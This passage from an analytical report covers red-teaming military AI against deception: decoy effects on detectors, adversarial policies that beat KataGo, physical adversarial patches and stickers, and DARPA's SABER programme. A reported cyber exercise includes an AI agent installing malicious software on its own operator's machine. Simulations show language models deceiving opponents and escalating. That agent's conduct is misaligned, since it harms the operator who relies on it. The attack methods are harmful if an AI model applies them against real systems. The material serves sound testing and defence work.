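The Chinese army also trains its own troops to deal with deception. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, so pilots had to tell them apart. *PLA Daily* has called for deception scenarios in simulations that teach commanders when to overrule a machine. Several Chinese companies sell deception equipment, including camouflage against cameras, radar and heat sensors, and full-scale inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. Articles and catalogues show what an army intends and can buy, but they are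 weak evidence of how well any of it works against a particular American or European AI model. Defense One links the Chinese work to the war in Ukraine, where deception has become more important because sensors cover so much of the battlefield.

### Decoy phones with AI personas

The United States is preparing its own deceptions against AI. In September 2026 the Pentagon invited small companies to propose a system of decoy mobile phones (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones*). Phones constantly give off data about their location and identity. The Pentagon warns that an adversary can use these data to learn people's daily routines, notice when a routine changes before a mission, and find sensitive sites from a cluster of phones or a sudden silence. It is asking for AI "personas" that generate phone signals like those of real people, to mislead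 enemy software that looks for patterns.

Although it is only a request for proposals, it describes a deception that is harder to test than a rubber tank. A single fake signal won't fool software that studies routines. The persona has to go to work, come home and break its habits as often as a person would, perhaps for months, and the false routine has to hide the change in the real one. If the Pentagon considers this worth buying, testers of its own intelligence software should expect an opponent to try it too. A team with only two days on a test range would have little chance of staging it.

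### What eighty decoys do to a detector

Ordinary dummy vehicles can make a detector's alarms much less reliable without making it any worse at finding tanks. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of real tanks but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of clutter (rocks, sheds and tractors) and 60 per cent of decoys. In an area with 20 tanks, 1,000 pieces of clutter and no decoys, it raises 18 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 64 per cent of its alarms are right.

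The enemy now adds 80 decoys, which cause 48 more false alarms. Only 18 of the 76 alarms, or 24 per cent, are right. The detector still finds 90 per cent of the tanks, so a test report that gives only the detection rate would show no change.

The officer would notice the change at once. If he fires 20 missiles at randomly chosen alarms, he can expect to hit about 13 real tanks before the decoys arrive and about 5 afterwards. If someone checks every alarm first, at five minutes each, the decoys increase the checking time from two hours and twenty minutes to six hours and twenty minutes, and the tanks may have left by then.

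The next table adds three possible changes to the detector, with all 80 decoys in place.

| Case | True alarms | False alarms from clutter | False alarms from decoys | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 18 | 10 | 0 | 64% |
| 80 decoys | 18 | 10 | 48 | 24% |
| 80 decoys, no clutter ever flagged | 18 | 0 | 48 | 27% |
| 80 decoys, 10% of them flagged | 18 | 10 | 8 | 50% |
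| 80 decoys, 10% of them flagged, but only 60% of tanks found | 12 | 10 | 8 | 40% |

Engineers who spend a year eliminating false alarms from clutter gain three percentage points, because almost all the errors now come from decoys. Teaching the detector to reject decoys helps much more. But a detector that learns to reject objects resembling tanks may also reject real ones, as in the last row, where it misses eight tanks instead of two. The enemy then benefits from the decoys even though the detector recognises most of them.

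The result also depends on numbers that a laboratory cannot measure, such as how many decoys the enemy can afford. In this example, 240 crude decoys that fool the detector one time in five cause the same 48 false alarms as 80 good ones. A test team therefore needs an intelligence estimate of what decoys cost and how many the enemy owns, and it should report results for several quantities, not just for the dozen decoys it had available.

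### Where deception tests fail

A test range may use the same inflatable tanks from that store for years, and developers may have photographed them for the training set. A detector can then learn to recognise a particular seam or sagging barrel, so the 60 per cent error rate could fall to 5 per cent on the range but not change for new designs. Older decoys may also lack the heat or radar echo of newer ones, so a system with thermal or radar sensors can easily reject them. A team can guard against both problems by buying current designs and withholding some from the developers until the test.

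A test is also weak if it relies on a single trick with no supporting evidence. A deception planner at Allied headquarters wrote in 1944 that an enemy acts on information only when at least one other source confirms it. Hans von Greiffenberg, a German general, similarly insisted that a deception must fit the overall situation. One expert cited by Daniel and colleagues thought that a deception should be 80 to 90 per cent true. If a test team puts one inflatable tank in a field with no tracks, no radio traffic and no patrol report, the officer may well ignore it. The team might then credit the system with resisting deception, even though the deception was unconvincing. A fair test would surround the false tanks with mostly real activity and supply a second source, which could be a false report to the language-model adviser.

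A deceptive story also takes time to establish, and short tests allow little of it. In February 1942 two German warships, the *Scharnhorst* and the *Gneisenau*, passed through the English Channel undetected because the Germans had gradually increased their jamming of British coastal radar. The operators became so used to the interference that they didn't realise their radar had become almost useless. An enemy might do the same to a drone whose developers retrain it on what it records, by showing it slightly more netting each week. A test on any single day would reveal little of this gradual change.

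A failure is hardest to notice when the people who invent the deceptions think like the people who built the system. If the developers assumed that tanks stay on roads, testers from the same office may never think to put one in a riverbed. In 1759 the French commander at Quebec left the cliffs behind the city weakly guarded because he thought them unclimbable, and the British army climbed them. People can also fall for a trick they are using themselves. During the Second World War the British controlled Germany's spies in England and used them to send false reports, yet for several years they failed to see that Germany was doing the same with Allied agents in the Netherlands.

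In *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), defence analyst Branko Ruzic proposes red teams that combine data scientists with military planners, liaison officers from allied forces and electronic-warfare specialists. He would allow a targeting model into operational trials only if it passes their deception scenarios. The article is an opinion piece and offers no evidence that mixed teams find more faults than teams of engineers, but the proposal is sensible because an electronic-warfare specialist will think of radio signals that an image-recognition engineer would overlook. For the invented drone, the team might add a retired tank sergeant who has spent years hiding vehicles from aircraft, and let him choose some of the tricks before anyone tells him how the model works.

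## Building an opponent that adapts

On the first morning of the invented drone's trial, the retired tank sergeant hides three vehicles at the edge of the wood, and the drone finds two of them. A real enemy would move deeper into the trees that night and try something else. If the test plan fixes every position in advance, the sergeant has to park in the same three places on the second day, and the team never sees how the drone performs against an enemy who learns. So the team has to decide what will play the enemy and how freely it may react. They can use game theory to measure how much that decision matters.

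### Exploitability

In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is always the other's loss. The *value* of a two-sided zero-sum game is the average result that a player can guarantee by playing as well as possible, whatever the opponent does. A system's *exploitability* is the gap between that value and what the system earns against the opponent that answers it best:

*exploitability = value of best play − result against the best-answering opponent*

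Suppose an enemy is hiding in one of two valleys, and a drone can search only one before dark. The drone's route planner picks valley A 70 per cent of the time and valley B 30 per cent. If the enemy hides at random, the drone succeeds half the time (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5). If the enemy has noticed the habit and always hides in B, the drone succeeds only 30 per cent of the time. Tossing a coin would guarantee a 50 per cent success rate wherever the enemy hides, which is the best the planner could do. The planner's exploitability is the difference, 50 − 30 = 20 percentage points.

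A test against the random enemy does not reveal any of those 20 points, because every planner scores 50 per cent in it, including one that always flies to valley A and would never find an enemy who knew that. Running the test ten thousand times would only measure the 50 per cent more precisely. The enemy needs very little information to adapt. If he counts ten searches, he has about an 85 per cent chance of seeing more in A than in B.

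A test opponent may also learn the habit only partly. If it hides in B four times out of five, it holds the drone to 38 per cent, and the team measures 12 points of weakness when there are really 20. Whatever opponent the team builds, the system is at least as exploitable as the test shows, and a better opponent might expose more weakness.

The definition requires a score that one side wants to raise and the other wants to lower, and war does not always have one. If the drone's report leads to a strike on a civilian convoy, both armies may be worse off. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) excludes cooperative tasks such as driving from its experiments because even the best possible driver may be exploitable in them. For the platoon in the wood, the team could use as its score the number of hours the officer keeps his reserve elsewhere, which the enemy wants to increase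 and the officer wants to reduce.

### Five ways to play the enemy

| Opponent | Cost | Realism | Repeatability | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Low, and almost nothing to run again | Low once the system does something the writer did not expect | Exact | Any trick the writer did not think of |
| Human expert team | High for every test | High, if its members know the enemy's methods | Poor, because people tire and learn | Faults that appear only after thousands of attempts |
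| Search program | Moderate, once a simulator exists | No better than the simulator | Good, with the same settings | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Opponent trained against the system | From hours on an ordinary processor to several processor-years | Often low, since it may win in ways no soldier would try | Good, but out of date when the system changes | Weaknesses its training never reached, and anything the simulator leaves out |
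| Language model | Low per run | Unproven | Limited, because answers vary between runs and versions | Habits from its own training that the enemy may not share |

A script can describe an adaptive enemy but can't respond to what defenders do. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day exercise at the Pentagon in April 2026 in which 14 executives from technology and security companies worked through a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific. In the scenario, an adversary used AI to launch cyberattacks that adapted faster than human defenders could respond. According to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, the participants also discussed how to lure and manipulate an enemy's AI agents. The Army wanted to know which existing tools were worth trying, and a written scenario is good enough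 for that, but the exercise didn't test anyone's defences against an attack. In testing, a script is most useful after each retraining, to check whether an old fault has come back.

Human experts can invent new attacks. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) follows seven security professionals who spent two days breaking into a computer network while ten teams of students tried to keep them out. One of the red team's leaders said the organisers expected custom malware unlike anything the students had seen.

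The professionals used AI agents for much of the repetitive work. While its operator was at lunch, one agent detected that a defending team had installed new software, looked up the default password, broke in and passed the password to other agents. Another agent began installing malicious software on its own operator's machine to see what the software did. The operator called this "absolutely the worst idea I have ever heard".

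An eleventh defending team, made up of as many as 32 AI agents, finished seventh. That result is hard to interpret because two members of the red team attacked the AI defenders while the others attacked the students, and the AI team might have placed higher or lower against different attackers. Comparing two versions of a system against human opponents is hard for the same reason, and the opponents also know more by the time they attack the second version.

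### Opponents trained against one system

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions repeatedly and shifts towards those that earn a reward. Developers usually train game-playing programs through *self-play*, in which each program practises against copies of itself. Testers can attack a finished system by freezing it and using reinforcement learning to train a second program that is rewarded only for beating it. Researchers call the second program's rule for choosing its next action an *adversarial policy*.

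Gleave and colleagues tried this on robots in a physics simulator. In one game, a two-legged runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned through self-play over at least 680 million time steps. The researchers trained new blockers against it for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores, without looking inside the runner's network. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of games. The best new blocker won 86 per cent. It lay on the ground in a contorted position throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched.

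To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then did worse against the ordinary blocker, whose share of wins rose to 78 per cent. But it won 99 per cent of games against the contorted blocker, which showed that the attack had worked entirely through what the runner saw.

Strange behaviour alone did not cause the failure. Blockers that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1 per cent of the time, so testers who had tried only those would have judged the runner robust. The attack was less reliable in a sumo game, where a player who falls loses at once. The trained opponents learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and did very well against one of three wrestlers but worse than ordinary opponents against the other two. Four-legged robots, which have fewer joints for an opponent to pose, were much harder to fool.

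These robots were not highly skilled, which left open whether a far stronger system would have similar weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose to attack KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their attacker could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output but could not read the network's parameters. The attacker first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

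The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. Training the attacker used 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker had more points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in a rematch.

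They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack. The second attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. Training this attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. Without look-ahead, the patched KataGo lost all 1,048 games. When it could examine 4,096 positions before each move, which makes it much stronger than any human player, it still lost 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games. At ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour even on a powerful home computer, the original KataGo lost 72 per cent of 50 games. It usually rated its chance of winning above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, and often until the last move.

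The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, so a tester who ranked opponents by strength would never have picked it. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness. But once the trick was known, people could copy it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 per cent of the time without computer help. The attacking program won only 6.1 per cent and 3.5 per cent of its games against two other Go programs it had never trained against, but human players have since beaten both with the ring trick.

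KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions where the trick was under way. By May 2023 the attacker won none of 50 games against a new version, even though that version examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for the equivalent of another 1,155 days on one graphics processor. Using a slightly different form of the ring trick, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5 per cent of 40 games at 100,000. Each win now took more computing, so they think that much more practice of this kind might eventually make the attack require too much computing to be practical.

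The earlier robot experiments had similar results. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the contorted blocker, that blocker's win rate fell to about 10 per cent, but the runner could no longer deal with an ordinary one. A runner trained against both kinds did better, although its losses to the ordinary blocker still rose from 48 to 57 per cent. New blockers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the contorted blocker had before the retraining, this time by tripping them.

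Defeating a recorded attack is weak evidence that a repair has removed the vulnerability. The team has to train a new attacker against the repaired system and count any loss of ordinary performance as a drawback of the repair.

### Stratego and fog-of-war chess

Go players can see the whole board, but Wang and colleagues suggested that methods from games with hidden information might produce players that are harder to exploit. Those methods have improved greatly since.

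Stratego is a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns what an enemy piece is only when two pieces fight. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky et al., 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego by playing 163 million games against itself. One of its networks proposes moves and predicts who will win, and another predicts what the hidden pieces are. Before each move, the program uses those predictions to generate many possible arrangements of the enemy's pieces, plays out its options against them and becomes more likely to choose the moves that turn out well.

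Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more titles than any other Stratego player. Its training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas an earlier industrial effort had spent millions without reaching the level of the best humans. The match was also a small test of whether the program could be exploited. Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt to him, and he had a cash reward for every win and three weeks to find a weakness. His failure to find one is encouraging but limited evidence, since he was one man playing twenty games, and years of human play had not exposed KataGo's weakness before researchers trained a program to look for it.

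In fog-of-war chess, players see only the squares to which their own pieces can move. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a program that relies on search during the game and runs on an ordinary computer. It lists every position consistent with its observations, usually no more than a million, and samples a few hundred of them. It builds a tree of possible moves and replies from this sample, then searches the tree for a strategy that neither side could improve on alone. Obscuro won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked player and 97 of 100 against others.

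Like the planner in the valley example, Obscuro would be easy to exploit if it were predictable, so it sometimes chooses among moves at random. It never chooses among more than three this way, and it randomises only when it calculates that doing so is safe. In a match of 1,000 games, it scored 70 per cent against a version of itself that randomised more freely, apparently because the extra randomness led that version to play worse moves.

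Such programs are becoming cheap enough for a test team to build. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play an online strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Such programs may also play in ways that no officer would suggest. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Libratus, a poker program, beat champions in 2017 with very large bets that top players did not use at the time.

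### What a game with known rules leaves out

Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which "fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Their own simulator runs millions of board updates a second. No one has a simulator that can model mud, netting, failing radios and tired officers at that speed.

The fog in these games also hides pieces but never shows false ones. A fog-of-war chess player who sees a bishop knows it is a bishop. A Stratego player can bluff by moving a weak piece boldly, but both players know exactly which pieces the other started with, and every fight reveals the ranks of the pieces involved. An inflatable tank breaks both guarantees, because it is not what it appears to be and was not among the pieces the other side knew to expect. Obscuro can list every possibility and cross off those that its observations rule out. An officer cannot make such a list,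 and even if he could, a false report might lead him to cross off the true possibility.

Ataraxos learned to guess hidden pieces from simulated games in which the pieces' true identities were available. Armies can record every vehicle's position on a training range, but they rarely get such a record of a real enemy. War also has no agreed set of rules or defined end, and it involves civilians and allies as well as the two main opponents.

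An opponent trained in a simulator will exploit the simulator's mistakes as readily as the system's. The first attacker trained against KataGo won partly because of a computer Go scoring rule that denied KataGo territory where the attacker had left stranded stones. Human players would normally agree to remove those stones and give KataGo the points. Similarly, if a drone simulator treats netting as perfect cover, the trained opponent will put everything under netting, which exposes a fault in the simulator rather than in the system being tested.

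These objections are weaker for parts of a system that face a simple, well-understood contest. To train an opponent against the drone's route planner, the team needs a map, flight times and places to hide, but not a realistic picture of a tank. The recognition model is less suited to this approach, because fooling it depends on exactly what the camera sees.

### Language models as the enemy

A language model can play an enemy from a page of instructions, without special training or a simulator that scores every move. It can also lie in ordinary language, which is useful when the system under test includes an adviser that reads messages.

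In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action. The action did not have to match the announced intention. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate the fog of war, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

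The models did deceive each other. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. It went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its actions at middle levels and 60 per cent at high levels. Its opponents had a record of its earlier moves but still failed to adjust to this pattern, which is a serious weakness in a simulated adversary whose main task is to notice habits.

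They did pick up on one habit, GPT-5.2's restraint, and exploited it in games without a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated suddenly, often against opponents that expected restraint, and won six out of eight. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. Even so, a red team that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have faced an unusually timid opponent.

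At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because the accident rule raised a lesser choice to the maximum. The options included eight concessions of various sizes, but no model chose one, even when it was losing badly.

Real enemies probably do not behave like this. The models' reasoning uses terms that strategists would recognise, such as credibility, reputation and windows of opportunity, but no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne replies that eighty years is a short record, and that crises which ended peacefully may have done so by luck. This is a fair point about nuclear weapons, but it does not explain why the models made no concessions at all, when real governments make them regularly.

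The simulations also had no human players for comparison. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also could not represent meaningful differences between opponents, which is the most serious failing for a red team because it usually wants to simulate a particular enemy.

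In Payne's simulations, the enemy's behavior depended heavily on which model played it. In the same alliance crisis, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack in a game that lasted 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond signaling. Some of the enemy's character also came from the instructions, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Models in that role explained how useful it was to seem unpredictable. A team that asks a model to play a brigade commander from a particular country will get a mixture of published text, the team's prompt and the model's leanings. Those leanings seem to depend on the country, since models in the benchmark that Callahan describes recommended escalation more readily for some countries than for others.

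It is easier to justify using a language model to write the opponent's false reports than to command its forces. A model could produce two hundred versions of a false patrol report in an afternoon, and an intelligence officer could throw out those that no enemy would send.

### An opponent for the invented drone

The drone's test team could begin by training an opponent against a frozen copy of the route planner. If the planner prefers valley A, the opponent should learn to hide in valley B. The tank sergeant would then try the opponent's best plans on the ground and reject any that need a forty-tonne vehicle to cross a bog. People can use strategies found this way, as the Go player did after learning the ring trick from a program's games. When the sergeant cannot make a plan work, the team should check the simulator before reporting a fault in the drone.

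He should also be free to depart from the program's plans and react to what the drone does each day, because he will notice things the simulator leaves out, such as engine noise or a gap in the patrols. The team can script whatever works and rerun it whenever the developers retrain the drone. If the developers change the planner to remove a habit, the team has to train another opponent against the new version, so it should budget for that second round from the start.

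## Testing sensors and autonomous vehicles in the field

Researchers use computers to design most attacks on vision models, and the attacks usually lose some of their effect outdoors. The loss ranges from almost none to almost total, so the drone's test team has to measure it on the drone's own recognition model.

### How an altered object changes a detector's output

A detector scores many regions of an image by how likely each is to contain an object, and reports the regions that score above a threshold. It calculates each score from many small visual patterns it learned in training, some of which have little to do with what a person would look for. An attacker who can work out how each pixel affects the score can design a printed sheet that changes many of these patterns at once and pushes the score in the wrong direction.

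Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 gives a parked lorry a score of 0.9. A sheet that lowers the score to 0.55 removes almost 40 per cent of it but leaves the lorry on the screen, while one that lowers it to 0.45 makes the lorry disappear. A small loss of effect outdoors can therefore make an attack useless.

Attackers try to prepare for that loss. Woo and Lee used a pattern to hide cars from an aerial detector, and varied its size, angle and brightness while a computer refined it. They also penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

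Sensors other than ordinary cameras have to be deceived in different ways. False radar echoes or navigation signals can mislead a vehicle without changing anything a camera would record. *Thermal Topology Collapse*, a 2026 paper on infrared attacks, points out that a thermal camera records heat, so an attacker cannot simply reuse a pattern designed for reflected light.

### From the computer to the car park

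A pattern twice as far away covers a quarter as many pixels, so its fine detail disappears first. Viewing it at an angle compresses it, bright sun can wash out its colours, and motion blurs it. Rain and haze reduce its contrast, but they can also make a detector miss vehicles without any enemy action.

Woo and Lee measured some of these effects by filming cars from a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. They compared a sheet on the car's roof with long strips laid around the car. In computer tests, the strips worked better, lowering the detector's score by 86 per cent on average, compared with 73 per cent for the roof sheet. Outdoors, the roof sheet worked better. With the car parked in the sun, it lowered the score by 75 and 71 per cent in two sets of runs, compared with 57 and 25 per cent for the strips. A red team that took only the best design from its computer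 tests outdoors would have chosen the weaker attack.

The roof sheet's best-known result, a score cut to between 20 and 34 per cent of normal, comes only from the 40-metre site. At the 60-metre site, the sheet cut the score to 21 per cent of normal in the shade, but only to 51 and 75 per cent in two sets of sunny runs. If a car normally scored 0.9, the sheet would lower that to 0.19 in the shade and to 0.67 in the sunny runs where it worked least well, which is above a threshold of 0.5. The sites also differed in background and layout, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from height.

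Movement had a mixed effect. In one set of runs, a moving car with the sheet kept 34 per cent of its score and a parked one kept 25 per cent. In the other set, the moving car and the car parked in the sun both kept 29 per cent.

Woo and Lee also simulated rain, fog and snow while designing some of the patches, and concluded that this did not help. The patches designed with weather were weaker by their main measure, the fall in the detector's confidence. But those patches reduced the detector's overall accuracy slightly more than the others did in all three placements tested on the computer, so whether simulating weather helps depends on the measure. The effect of real rain or fog is unknown because the outdoor runs compared only sun and shade.

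Woo and Lee's comparison with a random pattern matters more for a military test. The detector's accuracy on clean pictures was 56 on a 100-point scale. It fell to 6 with a designed roof sheet and to 20 with a randomly patterned one, so almost three-quarters of the loss did not depend on the design. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the designed patterns. The detector's confidence scores support this view better, falling 73 per cent with the designed sheet and 29 per cent with the random one. A test team should still fly over a plain tarpaulin before attributing a failure to adversarial AI.

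### Thermal cameras and second sensors

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes clothing with patches of aerogel, a very good insulator, which change how a person looks to a thermal camera. The clothing defeated a person detector in 80 per cent of indoor tests and 77 per cent of outdoor ones. Random patterns did so in 27 per cent of indoor tests and 23 per cent of outdoor ones, and the detector missed people in ordinary clothes 7 to 8 per cent of the time.

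This attack was only three percentage points less effective outdoors, but the camera was never more than 12 metres away, and the effect dropped quickly beyond 8 metres. The detector's threshold was also high, at 0.7, so a person who scored 0.65 counted as hidden. An operator could find some of those people by lowering the threshold, but would get more false alarms.

An attack can weaken as the target gets closer to the sensor. In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026), a person walked towards an infrared camera from 45 metres away to 15. The attack worked well between 45 and 25 metres but weakened at closer range, because the detector could pick out more of the person's own shape. A team that tested attacks only at 10 metres could therefore rank them in the wrong order for a camera 40 metres away.

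A second sensor makes deception harder, because a printed pattern that fools an ordinary camera may not hide a warm engine from a thermal one. But *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports that adversarial clothing evaded several detectors that combine visible and thermal images. The researchers tested the clothing from every side at distances of 2.5 to 20 metres, whereas some earlier methods had worked only within 30 degrees of straight ahead and at 3 to 6 metres.

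Vehicles have a similar weakness. *CDUPatch* (2025) uses colours that heat up differently, so a single patch can carry a pattern in both visible light and infrared. On a real car, the patch fooled detectors that combine the two, including detectors not used to design it, and it kept working across large changes of angle. The invented drone's team should therefore test both sensors together, against an attacker who knows about both.

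### Traffic signs on commercial cars

The best evidence on the gap between laboratory and field comes from civilian cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether stickers could stop cars from recognising traffic signs. They used four recent car models from major brands, stop signs and 25-mile-an-hour signs, and three published attack methods. They ran each method on two stand-in AI models because the cars' own software was secret.

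This gave 30 combinations, since not every car could read both signs. The researchers ran each combination three times, and the attack never worked in 28 of them. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent reported in the original papers for attacks moved to unfamiliar models. Poor copying probably doesn't explain the difference, because when Wang, Xie and colleagues repeated the original tests with their own versions of the attacks, two matched the published results closely and the third did better.

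The two combinations that worked succeeded every time, both against stop signs on the same car. One used a method that had transferred only 18.9 per cent of the time in its original paper. The method with the best published record, 89.8 per cent, failed on all four cars. Laboratory results therefore overstated the danger to most of these cars and badly understated it for one.

An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), claimed consistent success against a commercial car in real driving conditions. The two findings are compatible, because an attack that works reliably on one car can fail on another.

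Part of the explanation may be that some cars store the signs they recognise. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent the car from ever recognising it, whereas a false sign needs to be recognised only once.

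If the car gets *n* independent looks and the attack works on each with probability *p*, then:

*chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ*

*chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a car looks at a sign ten times and each look is independent, a sticker that works 90 per cent of the time hides the sign from all ten looks only 35 per cent of the time. A false sign that works on 10 per cent of looks gets into the car's memory 65 per cent of the time. Real looks are not independent, so the true difference is smaller. Even so, Wang, Xie and colleagues found that the success rates of some attacks fell from a published range of roughly 50 to 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less once they accounted for memory.

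Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because no attack fooled the one car without it, and the car that the stickers fooled had it. Differences in cameras, training data and models may matter as much.

The driving conditions also limit what the result shows. The researchers drove at 5 miles an hour on a sunny rooftop car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. The approach takes about 22 seconds at that speed but less than 4 at 30 miles an hour, so the cars had far more chances to recognise the sign than they would on a road. Three runs is also a small sample, because an attack that works one time in three would fail all three runs about 30 per cent of the time.

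If a military drone keeps every sighting on its map until someone checks it, camouflage netting would be less useful and inflatable tanks more useful, because the netting has to work on every pass and the dummy only once. The test team should find out how long the system keeps sightings before deciding which attacks get the most flying time.

### The gap that SABER is meant to fill

DARPA started its SABER programme because it could not tell how much of the laboratory evidence applies to military systems. The *SABER* page says researchers have usually tested attacks with far more control than an enemy would have on a battlefield, which leaves the real risks "largely unknown". The solicitation for Bastian's programme treats the published results as an upper bound on what attackers could achieve. But one attack worked much better against the stop-sign car than the attack's original paper would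 have predicted, which is a reason to doubt that bound.

The Pentagon has established procedures for testing the cybersecurity of systems in operation but no equivalent for AI. Bastian lists four things it lacks:

- tools that work outside a laboratory
- procedures for combining different kinds of attack
- a test ground where teams can mount physical, electronic and computer attacks together
- rules for certifying the teams

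His slides go further and state that operational AI red-teaming "does not exist".

DARPA's claim seems too strong. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) describes a trial in South Australia in late 2023, in which Australian scientists simulated electronic, optical and navigation attacks on British and American robotic ground vehicles. A Pentagon official called it "rigorous red teaming". But Cooper gives no results, and it isn't clear how much the attacks targeted the AI rather than the radios and navigation. DARPA's claim is easier to defend if it means that no one has a repeatable method.

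An earlier DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), looked for ways to defend models, while SABER concentrates on attack. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), making the tested systems more robust is outside SABER's scope, although the red team will share what it learns with the systems' developers.

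### Four kinds of attack, with no access given in advance

SABER's red team can use four kinds of attack:

- *Physical* attacks change the scene, for example with a printed patch that resists glare.
- *Adversarial-AI* attacks use knowledge of how models fail to design a misleading input.
- *Cyber* attacks break into the computers that store the data or run the model.
- *Electronic-warfare* attacks use emissions to corrupt what the sensors receive.

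The programme focuses mainly on combined attacks. A team might break into a vehicle's computer, copy the recognition model and use the copy to design a better patch. It might also tamper with training images so that a model fails in one kind of terrain but still passes on the test range. In SIGNAL Media's undated interview *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complains that earlier work has focused too much on the model.

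The solicitation requires the team to attack the vehicle through its AI. The team may alter a camera feed so that the vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly. This keeps the programme from repeating ordinary cyber tests, but judging the whole risk to a vehicle will also require results from a conventional cyber red team.

The organisers normally give the team no passwords, backdoors or model parameters beforehand. Getting access is part of the task, and the time it takes counts against the team. But DARPA says the team will receive general information about each system, and that the exercises will compare several access levels, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. The exercises will also vary how noticeable the attacks are.

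Three groups take part. Contractors build the attack tools, and one of them combines these into a single toolkit. Other developers, already working for DARPA or the government, provide the vehicles and drones. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the results. It is sensible to separate the attackers from the people who built the system, but the government team scores its own attacks, and those scores are also a measure of its own performance.

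### Two nine-month exercises

The plan covers 24 months: four of preparation, two exercises of nine months each, and two months to write up the results. Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment to set a baseline, then brings in the new ones.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
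|---|---|---|
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle driving to a goal | Autonomous rotary-wing drones on missions such as reconnaissance or strike |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, satellite navigation, laser scanning (lidar) and radar | Cameras and perhaps thermal imaging |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed | Share of missions completed |

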